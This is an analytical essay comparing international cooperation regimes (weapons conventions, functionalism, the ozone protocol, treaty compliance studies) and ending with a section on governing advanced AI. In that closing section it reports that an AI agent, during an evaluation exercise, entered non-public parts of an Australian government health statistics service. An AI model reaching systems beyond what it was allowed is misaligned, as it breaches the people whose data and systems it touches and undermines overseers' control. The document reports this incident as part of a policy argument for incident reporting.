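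The comparison supports all three explanations but cannot distinguish between them, because microbes differ from bulk chemicals in all three ways. Toxins are a partial exception, because they can be deadly in small amounts, like microbes, but do not multiply. The chemical convention covers two of them, ricin and saxitoxin, without obvious trouble. This is weak evidence that the ability to multiply matters more than the quantity needed, since few governments are known to have wanted to stockpile either toxin.

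### What the companies wanted

Chemical companies helped to design the inspections they would face. They advised negotiators, hosted trial inspections and, in the United States, lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty in 1997. The industry had a reputation to repair after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 and the sale of Western chemicals to Iraq's weapons programme. It also had a financial interest, because the convention restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that have not joined. American companies said they could lose about 600 million dollars a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The trade restrictions resemble those of the Montreal Protocol, and the biological convention has nothing similar.

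American drug companies opposed routine visits because a firm may spend years developing a strain of microbe, and a visitor could steal it by taking a single sample. Russian officials visited several Pfizer sites in 1994 under the three-way agreement, and by most accounts the visits hardened the industry's opposition.

These fears were reasonable but probably not decisive. Drug plants already admit government inspectors to check the safety of medicines, although those inspectors do not work for a rival country. British officials ran practice visits in the 1990s and concluded that companies could protect their secrets. Britain, Germany and Switzerland all have large drug industries, and their governments supported the protocol, though doing so carried little risk if they expected the United States to block it.

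Trade secrets and the industry's stance are hard to separate as causes, because protecting trade secrets was the main reason drug companies gave for opposing inspections. The trade penalty is easier to separate, because it gave chemical companies a reason to want their government to join the treaty, whatever they thought of inspectors.

### Military value and timing

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before there was any treaty. His advisers thought such weapons added little for a country that had nuclear weapons. The United States could accept a ban without inspection because it had already given up its own biological weapons and did not expect Soviet cheating to matter much. But both superpowers had huge stocks of chemical weapons, and each wanted to watch the other destroy its stocks.

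This explains the 1972 treaty quite well, but not the 2001 decision. By then the American government knew about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and took biological weapons much more seriously, yet it refused inspection. Its own defence research had also grown, so it had more to hide from inspectors.

The end of the Cold War certainly helped the chemical convention. The Soviet Union had refused foreign inspectors in 1972 but accepted the principle of challenge inspections in 1987. Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that timing matters more generally. Early rules for a new technology tend to be weak, because states are unsure of its effects and unequal in their ability to use it. Later rules mostly reinforce existing arrangements, because industries and institutions have grown up around the technology. The biological convention fits this theory fairly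 well, since it began just before genetic engineering and has changed little since. The chemical convention does not, because states imposed strict new inspections on an industry that was already more than a century old.

The strongest evidence that timing does not explain the difference comes from September 1991. The first Bush administration was then negotiating inspections of chemical plants, yet at a review conference in Geneva it opposed verification for the biological convention on the grounds that it would not work. It was dealing with the same Soviet leadership on both issues, so the difference must lie in the weapons, the industries or the defence secrets involved. The three technical difficulties explain why biological inspection would be less reliable, but several European governments knew about them and still thought inspection worth having. The United States judged that the harm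 to it from imperfect visits would outweigh the value of what they revealed, and nobody has been able to test that judgement without its consent.

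## Does cooperation work better when it is technical and attracts little attention?

Few voters care how postal services weigh transit mail or which radio frequency a pilot uses. This leaves officials free to compromise, which may be one reason the postal and aviation regimes work. An older theory, functionalism, makes the stronger claim that technical cooperation spreads from one field to the next until war between the participants makes little sense.

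### Cooperation need by need

David Mitrany published the classic statement of functionalism, *A Working Peace System*, in 1943. He wanted governments to start from a need they shared, such as running a railway, and give an expert agency only the powers that the task required. Most peace plans of the time began instead with a constitution for a league or a federation, which Mitrany thought would force governments to settle who held sovereignty before they had done anything useful together. Under his plan, membership would also depend on the task, so a railway agency might cover one continent, while an aviation agency would cover the world. *International functionalism and democracy* examines this doctrine, which Mitrany called "technical self-determination".

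The habit was supposed to spread because each agency would take over a piece of government too small to fight about. People would come to rely on the service, and one task would lead to another, as when countries that share a river for shipping find they also need to control its floods. Eventually countries would share so many services that a war would cut each of them off from dozens they used daily. The theory is appealing largely because it doesn't require governments to trust each other at the start.

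In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) wrote, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety," and asked experts to give the public "hard facts and practicable measures" instead of ideal formulas.

Western Europe is the best evidence for functionalism. In 1951, France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, although these industries had armed both sides in the war that ended six years earlier. By 1958 the same six had a common market, and today hardly anyone can imagine France and Germany at war. But American troops and a shared fear of the Soviet Union also kept the peace. The six tried to move directly to a common army, but the French parliament rejected the treaty in 1954.

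### Haas and the International Labour Organization

The political scientist Ernst Haas kept Mitrany's idea that cooperation could spread but dropped the idea that experts could stay out of politics. *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005) explains that, in Haas's version, interest groups and politicians back an international body when they expect to gain from it. The body's success then depends on how far its task can be separated from national power and status. Haas called the spread of cooperation from one field to a neighbouring one "spillover", which needed people to push for it, including the body's own staff and the groups that benefited.

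Haas tested the theory on the International Labour Organization (ILO), which has set labour standards since 1919. Unions and employers vote there alongside governments, so it was the most likely place for organised groups to pull governments beyond national politics. Haas coded more than 40 years of its conventions and found few of the effects the theory predicted. In *Beyond the nation state*, an introduction to a new edition of Haas's 1964 book, Ruggie (2008) reports that the ILO did build up a meaningful body of labour law. But workers, employers and governments wanted different things, so they agreed mainly on neutral technical services. Haas later looked at other global bodies and found that most cooperation stayed "encapsulated", meaning it continued in its own field without spreading to others.

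Haas studied only one organisation, the ILO. He had planned to compare it with the UN's food agency, but his young son's bronchitis cut short the family's winter in Geneva. Labour standards were also a poor example of a technical subject during the Cold War, because workers' rights were among the deepest disagreements between the two sides. The United States left the ILO from 1977 to 1980, complaining that it had become too political.

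The postal union is a fairer test of whether low-profile technical cooperation leads to peace, and the result is worse for functionalism. Every great power that went to war in 1914 had belonged to the union for more than 35 years. A functionalist could reply that there were too few international agencies then to restrain anyone. That may be true, but states have since created many more, and Russia invaded Ukraine while both countries belonged to nearly all of them.

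### Where technical matters stop

Stanley Hoffmann, Haas's best-known critic, distinguished the "low politics" of economic and social coordination from the "high politics" of sovereignty and defence. He argued that success in low politics would have little or no effect on high politics. Haas denied that the distinction was so clear and expected cooperation in Europe to spread from low politics to high politics.

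Haas was probably right that no firm line separates technical from political matters, but this helps functionalism less than it seems to, because political quarrels can spread into technical bodies as easily as technical cooperation can spread into politics. The postal union shut out Taiwan, and ICAO's members voted Russia off the Council and had to judge who was responsible for MH17. Hoffmann's doubt that cooperation would spread to security has held up better, since armed forces that share weather reports and radio rules still plan to fight each other.

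Others object to the reliance on experts. *International functionalism and democracy* discusses the criticism that Mitrany's agencies lacked democratic representation. The French reassessment *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international* finds that Mitrany put too much faith in common needs, as though experts could resolve a political conflict by debating it. E-International Relations adds that international bodies need experts but lose legitimacy by relying on them when a problem is not purely technical.

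These objections matter more once the public starts paying attention. In Europe, discreet officials and lobbyists could run integration as long as elections didn't depend on it. When politicians found they could win or lose votes over European policy, the officials lost control, and Haas coined the term "turbulence" for what followed. This is some of the better evidence that attention makes cooperation harder, because it compares the same countries and institutions over time. But the institutions' responsibilities had also grown from coal and steel to much of economic life, so voters may have started to care because more was at stake.

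### Attention and rivalry

The effect of attention on cooperation is easy to confuse with the effect of military rivalry, because the most dangerous weapons are also the ones in the news. Four cases help to separate the two effects.

| | Little military rivalry | Strong military rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Little attention** | Mail: nearly universal and durable | Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors |
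| **Much attention** | Ozone layer: nearly complete phase-out of the chemicals | Nuclear weapons: inspections and limits that are now weakening |

Rivalry seems to matter more than attention. Both regimes in the left column, where rivalry is low, have done well, and both in the right column, where it is high, are in trouble. The low-attention regimes in the top row have done no better than the high-attention ones in the bottom row. In the right column, the issue with more attention has even had the stronger regime. Inspecting weapons plants requires leaders willing to overrule their generals, as the Soviet Politburo did in 1986, and leaders rarely make that effort for an issue that attracts little attention.

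Four selected cases can't settle whether cooperation works better when it is technical and attracts little attention. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect than nuclear ones, for reasons unrelated to publicity. The ozone case is the strongest evidence that cooperation can succeed under intense public attention, because states gave up valuable chemicals.

### How states saved the ozone layer

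Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. American shoppers bought fewer CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and newspapers around the world were soon writing about "the ozone hole".

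Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first it required only moderate cuts. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that developed countries had to cut CFCs by 20 per cent from their 1986 level by 1994 and by half by 1998. Members can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone, so they did not need a new treaty each time the scientific findings got worse. By 1992 they had moved up the deadline for ending most CFC production in developed countries to 1996.

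Substitutes made it affordable to cut CFCs. Not all of them were ready in 1987, but DuPont, the largest producer, had said the year before that it could develop some within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and those with the best laboratories could expect to sell the replacements. Sunstein (2019), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes that cuts were worthwhile for some countries, including the United States, even if they acted alone. These countries therefore had no reason to cheat and were not in a prisoner's dilemma.

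Poorer countries wanted cheap refrigerators and had done little to cause the problem, but the protocol gave them a reason to join. It banned members from trading the chemicals with non-members, and members later extended the ban to some products that contained them. Taiwan could not join but followed the rules anyway to avoid the restrictions. Developing countries that joined got ten extra years to comply and, according to the International Trade Centre's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, money and technology from a special fund.

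The fund, which members agreed on in 1990, pays the extra cost of switching. If a factory has to spend 2 million dollars on new equipment that will save it 500,000, the fund covers 1.5 million. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both held out for such help. The trade ban and the fund were introduced close together, so their effects are hard to separate. For countries as large as China and India, which could make CFCs for their own markets, the money probably mattered more.

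Members also have to report their production and trade every year, as *The Montreal Protocol* from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) explains. Governments can lie in these reports, but scientists can check the total by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. The protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention, commits its members to systematic observation, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. In 2019 another group used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

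Air samples revealed the violation without a foreign inspector having to enter a Chinese factory. Such samples contain no information about air bases or missile plants, so monitoring under the ozone regime carries little risk of exposing military secrets. Detection took several years, however, and worked only because there were stations downwind. That delay would be dangerous in arms control, but it is more tolerable here because the ozone layer changes slowly.

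Members of the Montreal Protocol had cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent by 2011, and developing countries had cut theirs by more than 87 per cent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). UNEP reports that the total cut has since reached 99 per cent and that all 198 parties remain in the protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040. The protocol therefore does well on all four measures of success, including the hardest.

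The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, shows that little rivalry and much attention do not guarantee cooperation. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Fossil fuels ran most of the world economy and had no cheap replacement. Sunstein adds that because greenhouse gases accumulate, even eliminating all American and Chinese emissions would not have greatly reduced the problem. A country that acted alone would have paid a lot for very little benefit. Ozone was different because the chemicals that damaged it were cheap to give up, which had little to do with publicity.

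### Technical help between nuclear rivals

Technical cooperation faces a harder test between military rivals. Nuclear safety looks like a promising field for it, since nobody gains if a rival's bomb goes off by accident. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said of the locks that prevent unauthorised launches: "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this."

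The United States has not consistently followed Agnew's advice. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) uses interviews and archives to compare four American decisions.

| Country | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

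The usual explanation is political. Helping another country with its bombs may look like approval of them, or encourage it to take more risks with weapons it now thinks are safe. Ding argues that the technology also matters. The basic version of the lock, called a permissive action link, is an electromechanical device that blocks a launch until someone enters a code. An American can explain the principle to a Soviet official without revealing much about American warheads.

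Later safety devices depended more on the design of the weapon around them. Engineers can't fully explain such a device in a document, because some of their knowledge is tacit, learned by doing the work and taught only by working alongside others. During that work, they have to decide question by question what they can answer without revealing how the warhead works. Ding concludes that scientists will do this only after close technical cooperation has built trust. Sharing complex safety technology therefore brings back the disclosure problem, even though both countries want the weapons to be safe.

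American and Russian weapons scientists had this kind of contact. They began joint experiments soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, and a formal exchange on warhead safety followed in 1994. American and Chinese laboratories began building similar ties in the mid-1990s, but these ended in 1999 amid accusations that China had stolen American weapon designs. Pakistan accepted American equipment and training to guard its weapons after 2001. But the distrust was mutual, and Pakistani officials worried that any American device inside a warhead might contain a hidden switch to disable it.

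Politics alone could explain three of the four cases. Russia in 1994 was weak and friendly, and Americans feared that someone would steal its weapons. Pakistan had just tested nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the United States to help it make them. The Soviet case is harder to explain by politics, because the United States shared the idea of the lock with its main enemy in the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises. But it is only one case, and good relations between governments probably helped produce the trust that Ding credits to scientists.

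### Warships and reactor accidents

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, and their crews sometimes steered at the other side's ships to force them to turn away. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, one day before they signed SALT I. It required ships following the other side's to keep a safe distance. It also banned crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships, and from shining searchlights at a ship's bridge.

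The US and Soviet navies ran the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement themselves. They raised complaints at a yearly meeting, usually out of public view, and dealt with urgent ones through naval attachés. By American counts, serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the early 1980s. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other contacts between the two countries suffered.

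The agreement is in the same part of the table as biological weapons, with strong rivalry and little attention, but it worked. Incentives explain most of the difference. A collision damages both ships, and the other crew can see when a captain breaks the rules. Neither navy had to give up a ship or admit an inspector, and the agreement left out submerged submarines, whose positions are secret. The two navies were solving something close to a coordination problem within a larger rivalry. The agreement had less effect when a government wanted a collision. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea to challenge their right to pass through Soviet waters.

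The nuclear accident conventions, by contrast, were a response to a highly publicised accident. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactivity on their shoes. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions, which countries on both sides of the Cold War signed. One requires a country to give prompt warning of an accident that could spread significant radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for help.

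Countries reached the agreement quickly, partly because it required so little of them. The duty to warn does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which countries may report if they choose. There are no inspections or penalties. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Most independent scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its plants was responsible and never accepted the finding. Instruments abroad had also detected the CFC-11 emissions, but in that case China accepted the finding.

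### Quiet because it works?

International postal cooperation may attract little attention because it works, since people rarely write about letters that arrive. If so, a list of issues that attract little attention today will include many successful regimes, even if the lack of attention never helped them succeed.

The timing of attention would help to separate the two explanations. If low attention helps governments to cooperate, negotiations should succeed more often on issues that got little coverage beforehand than on equally contentious issues that got a lot. If attention fades because cooperation succeeds, earlier coverage should have little relation to the result, but coverage should fall once the regime starts to work. Ozone fits the second pattern, since it was front-page news in 1987 and is seldom in the news now. The Chicago conference of 1944 fits either explanation. Safety rules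 passed with little fuss while the dispute over routes reached Roosevelt and Churchill, but the leaders may have stepped in because their delegations were already stuck.

Sudden publicity from outside a regime is better evidence of whether attention harms cooperation, because the regime's own performance did not cause it. In 1999, spying accusations ended a scientific exchange between American and Chinese laboratories that had been making progress, so attention seems to have done harm there. The 2025 parcel suspension is less clear, because the president who stopped the old arrangement had real complaints about it.

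Some shocks encourage cooperation instead. Governments adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident, and ICAO's members adopted a ban on attacking civil airliners within nine months of the shooting down of the Korean airliner in 1983. Both events exposed a danger that most governments wanted to prevent, whereas the news in 1999 was that one partner had been stealing from the other.

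## Do functional regimes still look better across many treaties?

Mail, aviation and a handful of weapons treaties are too few cases to show whether functional regimes generally do better than security regimes. Hundreds of new international agreements take effect every year, most of them noticed only by the officials involved, so several researchers have looked for patterns in large samples. Compliance is the easiest outcome to count, but states may comply with a treaty because it requires very little of them.

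### Does good compliance mean success?

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments generally tend to keep their treaties. Officials find it easier to follow an agreed rule than to weigh its advantages and drawbacks every time, and the rule already reflects their government's interests because their government helped write it. When states break a treaty, it is usually because the text is unclear, they lack money or staff, or circumstances have changed. On this view, which scholars call the managerial school, help and discussion do more good than punishment.

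Chayes and Chayes present states' tendency to comply with treaties as a working assumption, because they think nobody can measure overall compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan. One could count that as two breaches on four borders, or as two breaches against many thousands of peaceful days.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but question what it shows. Governments choose what to attempt, so a good compliance record may only show that they avoid demanding treaties. They illustrate this with an imagined school board member who supports cuts to music funding. She goes to 15 concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse much less, and 15 in a rival district that made no cuts. She counts about the same small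 number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Compliance can be misleading. Suppose 100 countries each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year and would continue to do so without a treaty. Countries that break the treaty keep emitting 100 tonnes.

| | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Cut required of each country | 2 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
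| Countries that comply | 98 | 70 |
| Total cut | 196 tonnes | 2,800 tonnes |
| Share of all emissions | 2% | 28% |

The deep treaty would do slightly more good than the shallow one even if only five countries complied with it.

Adding up the cuts makes sense for pollution, because each tonne cut helps whatever other countries do. It makes much less sense for weapons, because a state that disarms while its rival cheats may be worse off than if it had never signed, so 70 per cent compliance could be a disaster. Governments therefore have a good reason to prefer shallow arms treaties that they expect everyone to keep.

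Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties need stronger penalties. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the deal. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each country would punish a breach for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

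The history of arms control partly supports them. The SALT II missile treaty allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides already planned. In trade, governments strengthened the penalties when they made deeper cuts. Under the old trade agreement, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, made approval of retaliation almost automatic. (The United States disabled its appeals body in 2019 by blocking new judges, so enforcement is weaker again.)

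Some violations were also plainly deliberate. Under the Washington naval treaty of 1922, two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent heavier than Japan had announced. Downs and colleagues cite Robert Kaufman's finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. The British Admiralty had therefore been too confident that governments would always find out about each other's warships, at least about their size.

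The INF Treaty and the first START treaty are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because both made deep cuts without any formal penalty for cheating. Downs and colleagues suggest that the cuts may be less deep than they look, since the Soviet Union was collapsing. This is plausible for START, signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but much less so for INF, signed in 1987. The argument also risks becoming circular if every apparently deep treaty without penalties is reinterpreted as shallow.

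They also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before countries ratified it. That may be right about the first few years in rich countries. But they were writing in 1996, before developing countries had to make most of their cuts. Those countries received financial help and also faced the threat of trade restrictions, so either school could cite the result as support.

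Aviation also has examples that support both schools. Many governments fall short in ICAO's audits because they lack trained inspectors, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Thailand, however, rebuilt its regulator only after other governments had begun to restrict its airlines. The managerial explanations do not account well for compliance with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe. Its text is clear, members had enough time to meet their obligations, and more capable governments complied no better than others.

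### What have evaluations of treaties found?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to measure treaties' effects instead of compliance in "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", a review published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Hoffman says on Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effect in numbers. It then pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

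Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments had intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and the sea, and security mostly failed to. Mathieu Poirier, one of Hoffman's co-authors, answered "Not really" when Nautilus asked him whether international treaties work (Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*).

Of the treaty features that negotiators could change, the team found that only enforcement seemed likely to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Poirier and Hoffman recommend it to policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. This seems to support Downs and colleagues, although the plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties, and managerial theorists do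 not object to publicity. The team also found that effective treaties worked through socialisation and shared norms rather than through slower legal processes, which is closer to what Chayes and Chayes would expect.

The finding about trade and finance is stronger evidence for economic cooperation than for functional regimes. Reducing tariffs is a collaboration problem in Stein's terms, since each government would like to protect its own industries while others open their markets. Maritime treaties are more like aviation treaties, because they also govern an international transport network, and their results were among the disappointing ones.

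The method also suits some treaties much better than others. Governments publish trade figures every month, so researchers can see whether trade grew after an agreement. Wars and nuclear weapons programmes are rare, so a change in their number is hard to detect. Researchers also usually need to compare members with non-members, and the most widely accepted treaties leave few non-members. This problem is as serious for the postal union and ICAO as for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the regimes that started the puzzle are among the hardest to evaluate this way.

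Some of the review's more startling results also need caution. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour. But governments choose when to ratify, and may do so when a problem is already growing. Joining can also lead officials and campaigners to count abuses that nobody recorded before. Similar doubts apply to trade, because countries that expect to trade more with each other are more likely to sign an agreement. An average for a whole field can also hide a few treaties that worked very well.

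### What do states write into their treaties?

If security agreements face stronger incentives to cheat, we would expect them to contain more penalties. Barbara Koremenos recorded in detail the provisions of 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. The main account is *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016). The figures below on punishment and assistance come from *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012). The last row comes from a working paper also called *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), which used an earlier sample of 145 agreements.

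| | Economic | Environmental | Human rights | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements in the sample | 103 | 43 | 41 | 47 |
| Include punishment for breaches | 46% | 9% | 44% | 17% |
| Offer help with complying | 1% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Give members a strong incentive to cheat (earlier sample) | 29% | 20% | 30% | 24% |

Economic agreements are almost three times as likely as security agreements to provide for punishment, although the incentive to cheat appears about equally common in both. The last row is a rough guide, since its 24 per cent represents only six of the 25 security agreements in the earlier sample. The row also leaves out agreements that states never signed because they expected cheating.

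Koremenos finds that states put penalties where they need them. An incentive to cheat raises the chance of a punishment clause by about 30 percentage points on average. But even after allowing for such differences, economic agreements are more likely to have one. She argues that a threat to punish is only credible if the other members will still want to carry it out once someone has cheated. Market penalties can be credible, as they were in the agreements that divided up the coffee trade, but a threat to rearm usually isn't, because rearming also hurts the state that retaliates.

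Governments may also leave punishment out on purpose. Koremenos suggests that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty understood that cheats could face penalties, although the text provides for none. Using her statistical model to look for other cases, she found 14 agreements that ought to have had a punishment clause but didn't. Their members differed more in how democratic they were than the members of other agreements did. Countries that differ a lot may find it easier to leave penalties vague. The evidence is thin, because there are so few agreements and the pattern disappears with another standard measure of democracy.

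A clause is also a poor guide to what will happen in practice. The Biological Weapons Convention counts as having punishment because members can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. Only six of the 234 agreements offer the managerial school's main remedy, help for members that struggle to comply, and three of those six also include punishment. But governments may provide such help in other ways.

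Monitoring follows a different pattern. Koremenos (2016), in the chapter *Monitoring provisions*, reports that 60 per cent of the agreements provide for some form of monitoring. The share is 89 per cent for disarmament agreements and zero for monetary ones. Arms control agreements therefore rarely lack monitoring provisions, although these figures count self-reporting by members the same as inspection. Economic partners seem to need less monitoring because they can usually see what the others are doing. In the earlier sample, uncertainty about members' behaviour was a problem in only 1 per cent of economic agreements.

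About half of all the agreements include rules for settling disputes, and the typical agreement lets members withdraw. More than 80 per cent of economic agreements have an end date. New START's fixed term was therefore not unusual, and an expiry date cannot by itself explain why arms treaties lapse. Whether governments want to renew an agreement when the date arrives matters more.

The economic agreements Koremenos studies cover money, investment, finance and farm commodities, but not post or aviation. The comparison therefore shows how economic cooperation differs from security cooperation, and only indirectly how functional regimes differ from security regimes.

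### Which organisations survive?

The best large-sample evidence in favour of functional regimes concerns survival. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 (39 per cent) no longer existed. These had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within two decades. Of the 24 founded before 1900, 11 were still operating, including the postal union.

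Technical and scientific organisations were significantly less likely to cease to exist than others, while security organisations did so more often than average. Security organisations tended to collapse during wars and other upheavals, and states tended not to replace them. Technical organisations often closed in peacetime, and states frequently set up a new body to do similar work. ICAO, for example, took over from an air navigation commission created under a 1919 convention. The higher survival rate of technical organisations therefore understates how durable technical cooperation is, because the work may continue after an organisation has closed.

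Technical work does not always protect an organisation from politics. The European Commission for Control of the Danube regulated shipping on the lower river from 1856, with its own ships, police and courts. It survived the First World War but ended in 1939, as the balance of power in eastern Europe shifted. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later *What Kills International Organizations?* likewise identifies outside shocks as a leading reason that international organisations end.

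The postal union may also have lasted partly because of its size. Worldwide organisations last longer than regional ones, and organisations with several broad tasks last longer than those with a single narrow one. A worldwide body can lose one region to war and continue elsewhere, as the postal union did twice.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of members withdraws, but that they tend to survive the departure of a dominant regional power. Many such powers later return, often after reforms. The American threat to leave the postal union in 2018 led to reforms, and the United States stayed.

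These data are much weaker evidence about arms control than about security organisations in general. They include only organisations with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat, which excludes SALT, INF and New START, as well as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no organisation of its own. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates do qualify, and both are still operating.

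An organisation that dissolves has not always failed, either. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, dissolved in 1991 because its members no longer wanted it, and few people would call that a setback for cooperation. Other organisations survive but do little, and researchers call these "zombies". Only about half of international economic organisations still function, and the rest are either zombies or dead.

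### The treaties that nobody signed

All these samples are drawn from agreements or organisations that exist. Governments usually put effort into negotiating where they expect to succeed, and when they fail there is no treaty to count. The French air plan of 1932, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons and the biological weapons protocol of 2001 would not appear in any random sample of treaties.

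This selection can have a large effect. Suppose governments face 100 shared problems in running services and 100 in security. They make treaties on 80 of the service problems, and 72 of those treaties work. They make treaties on only ten of the security problems, and eight of those work. A researcher who compares the treaties finds success rates of 90 and 80 per cent, but governments have solved 72 per cent of the service problems and only 8 per cent of the security problems.

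Samples of treaties may therefore make security cooperation look better than it is. They can also exaggerate what the treaties achieved, because rivals tend to negotiate when they already want to spend less on weapons. Counting treaties also misses some successes of functional cooperation, because companies or technicians settle some easy service problems among themselves without a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe partly avoided the problem of looking only at treaties by starting from a list of 24 weapons technologies and including those that states never managed to limit.

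The evidence that functional regimes succeed more is strongest for durability, since technical organisations outlast security ones. On effectiveness, treaties on trade and finance do well even though their members have reasons to cheat, while maritime treaties do badly even though shipping is a technical service. Effectiveness therefore probably depends less on being technical than on whether members can see what the others are doing and can penalise a cheat without hurting themselves much. The postal and aviation regimes largely have both advantages, but no large sample here tests those regimes directly, so the case for them still rests mainly on their histories.

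## Which of these conditions does advanced AI meet?

Whether advanced AI shares the advantages of the postal and aviation regimes depends on what governments want to agree on. They might want common safety standards and incident reports, or joint action against misuse by criminals and terrorists. They might also want to limit the most capable systems or military use, but these limits would be much harder to agree on and enforce.

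### Three problems

An accident in Australia shows why governments might want incident reports. In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. But the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Governments adopted an early-warning convention for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, but they have no equivalent for AI.

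Common standards would also specify what developers must test before they release a model. ICAO sets similar standards for aviation, but engineers in 1944 already knew roughly what made a flight safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, admits that current safety methods have "significant limitations". It sees no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

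American and Chinese interests overlap most on preventing misuse. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that after the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said their governments would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls preventing such misuse perhaps the most promising area for cooperation and proposes starting with cyberattacks and biological threats.

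The two governments may still disagree about the remedy. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and nobody can recall the copies. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. China's vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told other G20 ministers in September that openness was in AI's genes, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026).

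The most detailed plan for limits is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its draft treaty would stop all countries from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to control it. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods.

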